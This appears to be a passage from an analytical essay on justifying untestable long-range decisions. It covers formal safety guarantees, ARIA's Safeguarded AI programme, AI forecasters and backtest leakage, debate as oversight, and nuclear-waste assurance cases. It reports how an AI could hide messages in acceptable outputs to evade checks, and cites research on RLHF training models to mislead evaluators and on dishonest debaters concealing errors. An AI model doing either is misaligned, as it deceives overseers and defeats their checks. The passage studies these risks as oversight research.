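Dickson says the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, but that they expect to prove rates of zero. The reply calls this a false dichotomy. Some proofs settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether two subsystems can run at the same time. Others establish a limit, such as at most a 1% chance that a temperature exceeds 15 degrees. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate will approach a valid limit as the computer runs longer.

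The figure of 1 in 29,000 is a proven limit, which is better than an estimate in one respect, because deriving it from the assumptions involves no guesswork. But hydrologists estimated the 0.01 it depends on, and Dickson is right that the result can't be more reliable than their estimate.

He also expects guarantees to hold only over short periods, which would make them impractical. The reply proposes a method that uses short guarantees. A capable but unproved controller can run a system for as long as a simple, cautious one could still bring it back to safety. The verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead, and the cautious controller takes over before the system leaves the states from which it can recover. A separate monitor compares incoming observations with the model and also hands over control if they disagree. The reservoir's operators could renew their seven-day guarantee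 every morning and switch to cautious releases after the first inflow above 30.

This answer works well for dams and power grids, where observations arrive constantly and there is a safe state to return to. An untestable decision usually lacks both. In the emissions example, a committed world never recovers, so a backup policy cannot return it to a safe state, and decades may pass before anyone notices the model was wrong. The reply recommends its methods for fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, and excludes problems that depend on individuals' actions in ways that do not average out. A century of political and economic responses to a green transition fits these criteria poorly.

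### Specifying harm

Critics most often attack a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should make only products that have been proven safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has trillions of much larger cells.

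The reply suggests a narrower specification. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a program would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The check is conservative, since it would also block some useful gene therapies, and the reply concedes that it is too hard at present. It avoids simulating whole bodies, but it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", so a virus that destroyed the wheat harvest would pass.

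Specifications for much simpler systems can go wrong in the same way. An AI system that recommended a release of 12 every day would meet the reservoir's specification. If the reservoir started at 60 and a dry spell stopped all inflow, these releases would empty it in five days and leave the town without drinking water.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can verify the network itself, because even a small one contains billions of numbers, far too many for the available tools. This rules out proofs about the network's internals, but the verifier described in the reply checks the system's outputs, as the program at the reservoir does. Those outputs must be checkable against a precise specification, so the reply excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to check this way.

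A very capable system might still hide messages in its acceptable outputs. If the AI system can recommend any release from 0 to 12 in steps of a hundredth, it has 1,201 options and could pass on about ten bits a day. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one, or at least to limit the number of options. Allowing only whole numbers would leave 13 options, which could carry fewer than four bits a day.

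### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set the goal of showing convincingly that AI could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains. ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for a first round of application projects and planned £8.4 million for a second.

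One of the first-round projects concerns a future British grid with millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Separate AI agents could learn to coordinate these devices, but according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), grid operators have not adopted the technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to write safety specifications and build a platform for testing solutions.

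The programme has since changed course. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he had cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped the second round of applications in the physical world but allowed the first-round projects to finish.

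Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. Her new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on checking powerful AI through such gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the award at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

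ARIA's showcase for the physical world is a project on the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. The agency describes continuing work with companies, but it does not describe any guarantee that has been checked against the performance of a real supply chain. The programme has moved towards software for strategic reasons, so the move does not prove the critics right about physical systems. But they did expect verification to succeed first, and perhaps only, in software.

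Ammann still lists water operations and climate prediction among possible applications. She also foresees planning tools whose recommendations carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model", a phrase that would also describe Botta and colleagues' contract. She suggests that for climate and other scientific models, the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency. A proof of consistency might show, for example, that the climate and economic parts of a model use the same population figures, but not that the figures are right.

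### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the amount of work needed to write proofs was a strong practical objection to the formal-guarantee claim. That amount is now falling quickly. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, traces the change to mathematics, where AI systems learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a new system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in less than a week. In October it released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

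Software followed within weeks. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and a company named Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, compared with about 200,000 for the entire seL4 proof of 2009. They concern the compiled code, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

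Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in several popular apps. According to a report in Punjabi by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), the agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean, and the project took four weeks instead of the years that experts would normally need. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the work did not cover the whole app, that Google did not disclose the cost, and that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation had made the project faster. The agents therefore account for only part of the time saved.

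An AI system that writes proofs would save an adviser on climate policy much of the labour behind premise 4. Botta and colleagues wrote their general proof by hand and applied it to a model with eight states. With such a system, an adviser could prove faster methods correct for larger models, or prove for what range of each probability a recommendation holds. The proof checker would still verify every step, so the adviser would not need to trust the AI system's reasoning.

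### The cost of the right specification

Mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem long before any AI system attempted it. For most software, nobody has written such a statement, and Metz notes that someone must first specify how a program should behave. A security property covers only a small part of that behavior, so a library for reading photographs could be secure against every attack and still display them upside down.

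Early evidence on whether AI can write specifications is mixed. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave language models 189 programming tasks in Lean and compared their specifications with ones that people had checked. In a single attempt, the best model wrote a specification that allowed the right results and excluded the wrong ones in about half the tasks. It completed a proof in fewer than one in twenty. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) supplied the specifications themselves. Models then produced a program with a valid proof in 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving.

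Those models are long out of date, and newer ones have largely overcome the weakness in proofs. Their specifications may have improved as much. But the specifications could be marked only because these were short exercises with a known right answer, and nobody has a reference answer for what a climate policy should achieve.

In the Signal project, people still took responsibility for this step. Researchers worked with several AI models to turn the protocol's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. This is a sensible check on the specification as well as on the AI agents, since a specification that was too weak would have let the bugs through. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a known kind.

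Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people examine them. One method in the reply is to have an AI system search for surprising consequences of a specification. If the townspeople learned from such a search that their reservoir might run dry within five days, they would probably add a minimum water level to the specification.

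An AI system could also have helped with the theory of optimal policies. If asked to compare the step-by-step value V with the value of the complete totals, it might have found a case in which they differ. Somebody would still have had to think of comparing them, and researchers would have had to decide which of the two they cared about.

Proofs that take little effort also make it easier to justify a conclusion chosen in advance. An adviser could try dozens of reward functions, keep one that favours delay, and present the resulting policy as provably optimal. A government can protect itself by asking for the best policy under each goal that its critics propose.

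## Judging the adviser when the advice cannot be tested

Some of the numbers in a decision problem are judgements. In the emissions example, no climate model can supply the chance that a decision to start the green transition fails, so a government would have to ask someone who knows politics. If it cannot check the answer, it can still look at how that person's earlier forecasts turned out, much as patients ask about a surgeon's past operations.

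A good record would be a kind of support that premise 3 leaves out, because the outcomes of other forecasts would stand in for the missing outcome of this one. But the step from a good record on short questions to trust on long ones takes three premises:

- The record is real. The adviser made the forecasts before the answers were available, and nobody picked out the successes afterwards.
- The skill is the same. Whatever made the adviser good at questions about next spring also helps with questions about the next century.
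- Conditions persist. The regularities behind the earlier forecasts still hold when the later ones fall due.

If all three hold, about 70% of the events that the adviser considers 70% likely will happen. This has the form of a guarantee, since it rests on listed assumptions. But critics can dispute a transition function one number at a time, and they have little to examine in the assumption that "the skill is the same". The 70% figure also describes many forecasts together, while the government has only one decision to make.

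### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a ministry asks three advisers which of ten bills parliament will pass, and parliament passes three. A cautious adviser gives every bill a 30% chance. An informed adviser gives 60% to five bills, including the three that pass, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the informed adviser helps the ministry tell the bills apart. An overconfident adviser picks the same five bills but gives each a 90% chance, although only three of them pass.

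The most common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, captures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Adviser | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Yes | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.21 |
| Informed | Yes | (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.12 |
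| Overconfident | No | (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.165 |

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by giving that figure, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

Luck can produce an excellent record if enough people try. When a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, about one of them gets all ten right, and a client who hears only about that person will mistake luck for skill.

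### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Scored records of long-range forecasts are rare. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, for a foundation that wanted to know how far to rely on its own forecasts. He concluded that little of value could be learned from the evaluations he found.

Many old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, someone predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 was precise enough to score (the actual figure was about 370). But even precise forecasts seldom came with a probability, or with a simple rival forecast, such as a continued trend, to show how hard the question was. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind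 the best-known exercises never went back to check their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a large tournament known for its best performers, the "superforecasters", avoided most of these faults, but most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

The best evidence so far comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected some much longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and could score them in 2022. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), forecasters judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged, in 40 cases, whether borders would change or regions would break away.

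The researchers compared specialists with well-educated generalists, and both with two mechanical rules. One rule always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change did occur, which nobody could have known at the time. The Brier scores at 25 years were:

| Topic | Specialists | Generalists | Actual share | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
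| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The specialists were skilled at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and 9% to the others. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the specialists' advantage on this topic was larger for more distant forecasts.

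Specialists did no better than generalists at predicting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, while political science has fewer durable principles for predicting when borders move. If so, whether a skill carries over depends on the topic as well as the length of the forecast. A government could not have inferred from the weapons specialists' success that it should trust the border specialists.

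The study is small, as its authors stress. The 1988 group had 13 members, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34, 11 of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The only new nuclear powers in the data are India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' advantage at spotting them is based on three countries. The researchers also chose matters that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of being right.

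One event could have reversed the ranking of the two groups on another question. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average score over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). For the period up to 2097, the specialists gave 40% and the others 42%, so knowing which group has the better record hardly changes the estimate.

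A more recent tournament produced the opposite problem, as two groups with similar records made very different long-range forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give a government no reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

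### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can build a track record much faster than people can. A typical AI forecaster is a large language model that searches the news, gathers data and gives a probability with its reasons.

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and that it expected them to stay ahead until mid-2027. The gap had shown no sign of closing in earlier contests on the platform. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

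ForecastBench is a regularly updated test with questions from prediction markets and public data. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters and projected parity in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

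Critics doubt that ForecastBench compares people and models on equal terms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The firm sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair. The institute acknowledges that its first group of superforecasters and the latest models have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

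In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the entrants with the market prices they receive with some questions. None reliably beat the price after he corrected for the number of entrants tested. The correction matters because if 500 forecasters with no advantage each take a test they have a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, about 25 will pass. A government could apparently have done as well on these questions by reading the price.

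For untestable decisions, how far ahead the forecasts reach matters more than who won. Questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within the season. ForecastBench started in 2024, so its oldest scored forecasts reach only about two years ahead. A system released last spring has a live record of a few months. Unlike the weapons specialists of 1997, who had been the same people throughout, the system would be 25 years out of date by the time a government had 25 years of results for it.

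The systems will still answer long-range questions. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger asked one system whether Americans would have half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. After five minutes it put the chance at 7%, citing the more than 200 viruses that cause such infections and fifty years of failed vaccines. These reasons are sensible and a critic can check them, but nobody can score the forecast before 2040.

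Policy advice also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the government takes a certain option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts when the institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, but forecasts can be scored only for the option the government takes. A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. If governments tend to cut taxes when a recession is coming, recessions are more likely after tax cuts, even if the cuts prevent some of them.

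### Backtests and leaked answers

Researchers can try to get a longer record without waiting by giving an AI system only the information available at some past date and asking it about events since then. But it is hard to keep the system from having access to the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found several ways that answers can leak into such tests, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

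The choice of test questions can give away their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", which someone wrote in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have a known answer in 2025 only if that answer is no, and a system given the test date can deduce this. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw.

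Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. They got pages about American politics, although hardly anyone connected that date with politics before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. In other cases the system may have had access to human forecasts of the same events, so it could have matched human forecasters just by copying them.

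A developer can also gamble for a high score. If one election will influence the answers to a hundred questions, a system that assumes a particular winner has an even chance of an outstanding score, while a calibrated system would hedge every answer and rank in the middle.

A small leak of information about the outcome can badly distort a forecast's score. Suppose that, without the leak, a forecast would have given a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this as a general rule for forecasts that move towards the truth in this way.

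Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for a leak does not work. Testers compare a model's scores on events from before and after the end of its training data, and suspect a leak if it does better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only events that resolved after their training data ended, and it wrongly flagged four of them. A model's legitimate knowledge is most useful for events soon after its training data ends, and its scores decline as that knowledge ages. They prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this decline from a leak.

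Testers can check whether a model has already seen the answers by using outside information, such as the scores of a similar model that could not have seen them. Zhang and Stadie tested five models this way that the usual check would have flagged, and found no significant leak at the dates they tested, so backtests can still be useful. But this does not extend to very long forecasts, because a clean 25-year backtest would need a system trained only on text from before about 2001, which nobody would consult today.

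### Do the probabilities fit together?

Consistency tests avoid the wait altogether, because they compare an adviser's forecasts with one another. Take two bad outcomes in the emissions example: *A*, the world becomes committed to severe climate impacts during the first decade, and *B*, the decade ends with a weak economy. The probabilities of any two events must satisfy

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

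P(*A* or *B*) therefore cannot be greater than P(*A*) + P(*B*), or less than either P(*A*) or P(*B*). If the government delays the transition, the model gives a probability of 0.28 for *A*, 0.34 for *B* and 0.532 for at least one of them, which implies 0.088 for both.

Suppose an adviser who answers from intuition also gives 0.28 for *A* and 0.34 for *B*, but puts the chance of at least one at 0.70. That chance can be at most 0.62, the sum of the two. A trader could exploit the mistake using prices the adviser considers fair. The trader sells the adviser, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if at least one event happens, and buys from the adviser a dollar ticket on *A* for 28 cents and another on *B* for 34. The trader is now 8 cents ahead. If neither event happens, no ticket pays, and if only one happens, the payments cancel. If both happen, the trader gains another dollar. The adviser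 therefore loses money in every case.

An adviser can pass this test and still be wrong. Someone who gives probabilities of 0.05 for *A*, 0.34 for *B* and 0.37 for at least one of them is consistent. The model is consistent too, but the two differ by a factor of more than five on the risk to the climate. In the two-step problem, an adviser could consistently put the chance that the world stays uncommitted after a delay at 0.75 or at 0.80, but these figures lead to opposite first choices.

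Other tests compare an adviser's forecasts over different periods. If the risk of a nuclear war is 1% every year, independently of earlier years, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An adviser who gives 1% for next year and 5% for the century has to explain why the yearly risk will fall so steeply. Tetlock and colleagues report that their nuclear specialists, who were more accurate, also came closer to this formula than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant in one analysis.

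AI systems often fail such tests because they usually answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster for the chance of each event and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%, but the root-mean-square error was about 22 percentage points.

Making the forecasts consistent is much easier than making them accurate. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it also makes the first forecast wrong. Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on about 1,600 questions from mid-2026. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction they measured and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking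 a language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse.

For their own method, the researchers trained a model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasons behind them. This improved the score by 9.3% but left between a tenth and a fifth of the inconsistency. Without the reasons, the improvement fell to 2.7%. So the most consistent forecasts were not the most accurate. Even for these questions, which all resolved within months, the researchers needed the outcomes to find out which repairs had helped.

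Inconsistency is still a useful warning, because contradictory forecasts cannot all be right and earlier studies found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to be more accurate. The warning loses its value once developers train systems to pass consistency tests, because training can remove the contradictions without correcting the underlying beliefs.

### Letting two systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a person could supervise a more capable AI system by having two such systems argue opposite sides of a question. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Suppose one system claims that delaying the green transition is better over seven decades. Its opponent only has to point to one wrong value among the 84 in the calculation, and a judge who could not do the whole calculation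 can check that value.

Some experiments support the idea. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some firm evidence.

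Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate worked better than having a single system argue for an assigned answer. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and science questions.

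Beth Barnes and Christiano described a deeper problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate, so the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why. An adviser could do this in a forecast for 2225 by multiplying forty probabilities that each look plausible but are slightly too high.

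All these experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could tell whether the judges had improved. Disputes about the far future offer less to check. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks for four months, and the organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The participants were people rather than AI systems, but they had time, an incentive and plenty of knowledge. Debate can still help a government by exposing a false quotation or an error in arithmetic.

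### When approval replaces outcomes

A firm that takes bad advice on routes will notice and change its adviser. When no outcome shows whether the advice was good, the next contract often depends only on the client's approval, which may favour the wrong people. Suppose half of all advisers are careful and right 80% of the time, and half are charming and right 50% of the time. If clients approve 40% of the careful advisers and 80% of the charming ones, two-thirds of the approved advisers will be charming. The approved group will be right 60% of the time, compared with 65% for advisers chosen at random.

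Developers of AI systems can create the same problem in training. They commonly collect people's ratings of a system's answers and adjust the system to earn higher ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on hard reading and programming tasks, giving evaluators only a few minutes for each answer. The training made the model better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming task. The researchers could measure this because they had the right answers. Nobody has the right answers for advice about the next two centuries, so the same training could go wrong without anyone noticing.

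*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The results don't show whether the same systems would give accurate advice, because false claims can persuade people to donate as well as true ones. In an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate (Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025).

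Persuasion is evidence of truth only if true claims persuade more often than false ones, and that evidence weakens as an adviser gets better at winning either side of an argument. Suppose a government is undecided between two options, and a system would convince it 80% of the time if it argued for the better option and 70% of the time if it argued for the worse one. Being convinced should raise the government's confidence in the recommended option from 50% to only about 53%. If the system succeeded 99% and 98% of the time, confidence should rise to only 50.3%.

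A client can find out how far this applies by asking the system to argue for the opposite option too. The client can also require the adviser to attach forecasts for the next two or five years that rival advisers would dispute, and base part of the adviser's pay on how accurate they are. The client can then check part of the advice against outcomes. But an adviser who knows which forecasts count can work hard on those and still rely on charm for the rest.

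## How decisions lasting centuries are justified in practice

Governments have to put nuclear waste somewhere and defend coastal cities against rising seas, but nobody can wait for the results or prove that the plans will work. Regulators and engineers still have to explain why they accept one plan and reject another. If any of these explanations amounts to a guarantee without relying on outcome tests or formal methods, premise 3 is false.

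### The assurance case

In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil platform has to convince a regulator that the platform is safe enough to run. Parliament introduced this duty after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator submits an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety.

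A justification starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones. For a nuclear waste repository, the main claim might be that nobody living nearby will receive more than a certain dose of radiation. That could depend on metal canisters staying sealed for 100,000 years, on clay keeping flowing water away from them, and on the rock delaying anything that escapes. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence, such as corrosion experiments or measurements in boreholes.

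Formal verification can be part of the evidence, for instance for the software that shuts down a reactor, but most of the other steps are not proofs. An experiment may establish how copper corrodes over ten years, but someone has to judge whether it will corrode the same way for the next 100,000. The structure helps critics find such judgements and see which conclusions depend on them.

### How a leak becomes a dose

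The main calculation in a repository's safety case is the performance assessment, which simulates the site far into the future and estimates how much radiation people would receive. *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, in the US government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), describes the procedure in detail for Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site that set off the dispute about validating groundwater models.

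The analysts first list whatever might affect the repository, from slow corrosion to earthquakes, and estimate how likely each item is. The Department of Energy, which would run the repository, leaves out anything with less than 1 chance in 100 million of happening in a given year. An event at that threshold has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years, and about a 1 in 100 chance within a million. A volcanic eruption through the repository narrowly passed the threshold, because a panel of experts had put its probability at about 1.7 in 100 million a year.

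The analysts then combine the items into scenarios. For each scenario, they calculate when the canisters fail, how fast water dissolves the waste, how far the water carries each radioactive substance and how much reaches a well. A barrier is anything that substantially slows the water or the waste, such as a canister or a layer of rock.

The person at the well is hypothetical and is assumed to live above the most contaminated groundwater, drink two litres of it a day and eat like the people of nearby Amargosa Valley. In this example, each litre contains one becquerel of radioactive iodine-129, which means that one atom decays every second on average. Each becquerel swallowed gives a dose of about 0.11 microsieverts, a unit that reflects the harm radiation does to the body. The person drinks 730 litres a year, so the yearly dose from drinking is about 80 microsieverts.

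The analysts repeat the calculation many times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as the rate of corrosion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides on the licence, compares the average dose with a legal limit. This is the same measure as in the emissions example, and it can be low even when an unlikely event would cause a very large dose. Suppose the dose is 10 microsieverts a year without an eruption and 50,000 after one, and the chance that an eruption has happened by then is 1 in 5,000. The average is about 20 microsieverts, well below a limit of 150, although anyone living there after an eruption would receive more than 300 times the limit.

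### Ten thousand years, then a million

The radiation dose limit at Yucca Mountain is 150 microsieverts a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and 1,000 microsieverts a year after that, up to a million years. The average person receives about 2,400 microsieverts a year from natural sources.

The original 2001 rule covered only the first 10,000 years, so a design whose canisters all failed in year 10,001 could have met it. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wrote the rule, a federal appeals court ruled in July 2004 that the 10,000-year period was inconsistent with the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy had recommended a limit on exposure at the time of peak risk. EPA (2008) kept the limit for the first 10,000 years and added one for the period after that.

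The rules also limit which changes analysts may consider. Analysts have to vary the geology, water and climate, using cautious but reasonable assumptions, but they must assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they were when the department applied for its licence. Nobody expects people to live as they do in Amargosa Valley today for a million years, but the assumption lets analysts calculate a dose without predicting how people will live, which nobody can do. The resulting dose applies only to people who live as the valley's residents do now. For human intrusion, the rules prescribe a single scenario in which people drilling for water with present-day methods go straight through a decayed canister and do not seal the hole carefully.

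In its 2008 application, the department projected average doses of at most about 2 microsieverts a year in the first period and 20 in the second. The government stopped funding the review in 2011, before the NRC had decided.

### "Reasonable expectation"

The NRC may issue a licence only if the department demonstrates a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet the limits, meaning that the commission is satisfied on the basis of the full record. The standard is "less than absolute proof because absolute proof is impossible to attain", given the uncertainty of projecting the site's performance over such long periods. The department may not ignore an important quantity merely because it is hard to measure, and it must examine the full range of defensible values, not only the extremes.

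The EPA's reason applies to proofs about the actual mountain, which Botta and colleagues do not offer either. A formal proof could establish that the department's program calculates the average dose correctly from its inputs. The NRC would still have to judge whether the list of scenarios is complete and the corrosion rates are right. Reasonable expectation is weaker than a guarantee because its conclusion does not follow from a list of assumptions. The American rules are consistent with premise 3, but if a regulator can responsibly license a repository without a guarantee, it is unclear why advice should need one.

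### A natural reactor and a sunken cannon

Laboratory experiments last a few decades at most, so geologists look for natural analogues, which are places where a similar process has been going on for much longer. The best known is at Oklo in Gabon. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from its mine contained slightly too little of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. About two billion years ago, when that isotope was more common, groundwater in the ore had allowed chain reactions to start. They continued on and off for hundreds of thousands of years.

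The reactions produced plutonium and many of the other substances found in spent fuel, with no canister around them. Most of the plutonium decayed very close to where it had formed, while much of the iodine and caesium escaped. This is good evidence that some rocks can hold plutonium in place. It is weaker evidence that the rock at Yucca Mountain would, because air reaches the tunnels there and uranium dissolves more easily in water that contains oxygen. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, as with the balanced rocks in California and New Zealand, because geologists could only find ore that groundwater had not washed away.

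Old metal objects can also provide evidence. The Swedish warship *Kronan* sank in 1676, and one of its bronze cannons lay partly buried in clay for about 300 years. Researchers estimated that it had corroded by about 0.15 thousandths of a millimetre a year. Finland's planned canisters have a copper shell about 5 centimetres thick, which will last more than 300,000 years if it never corrodes faster than the cannon did.

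That statement is a guarantee as defined at the beginning, because it follows from a listed assumption, and anyone can check it with one division. Premise 3 is therefore too narrow if formal methods have to involve a computer. People gave mathematical guarantees long before proof checkers existed. A checker becomes valuable when the reasoning is too long for readers to follow reliably, as it is in a performance assessment.

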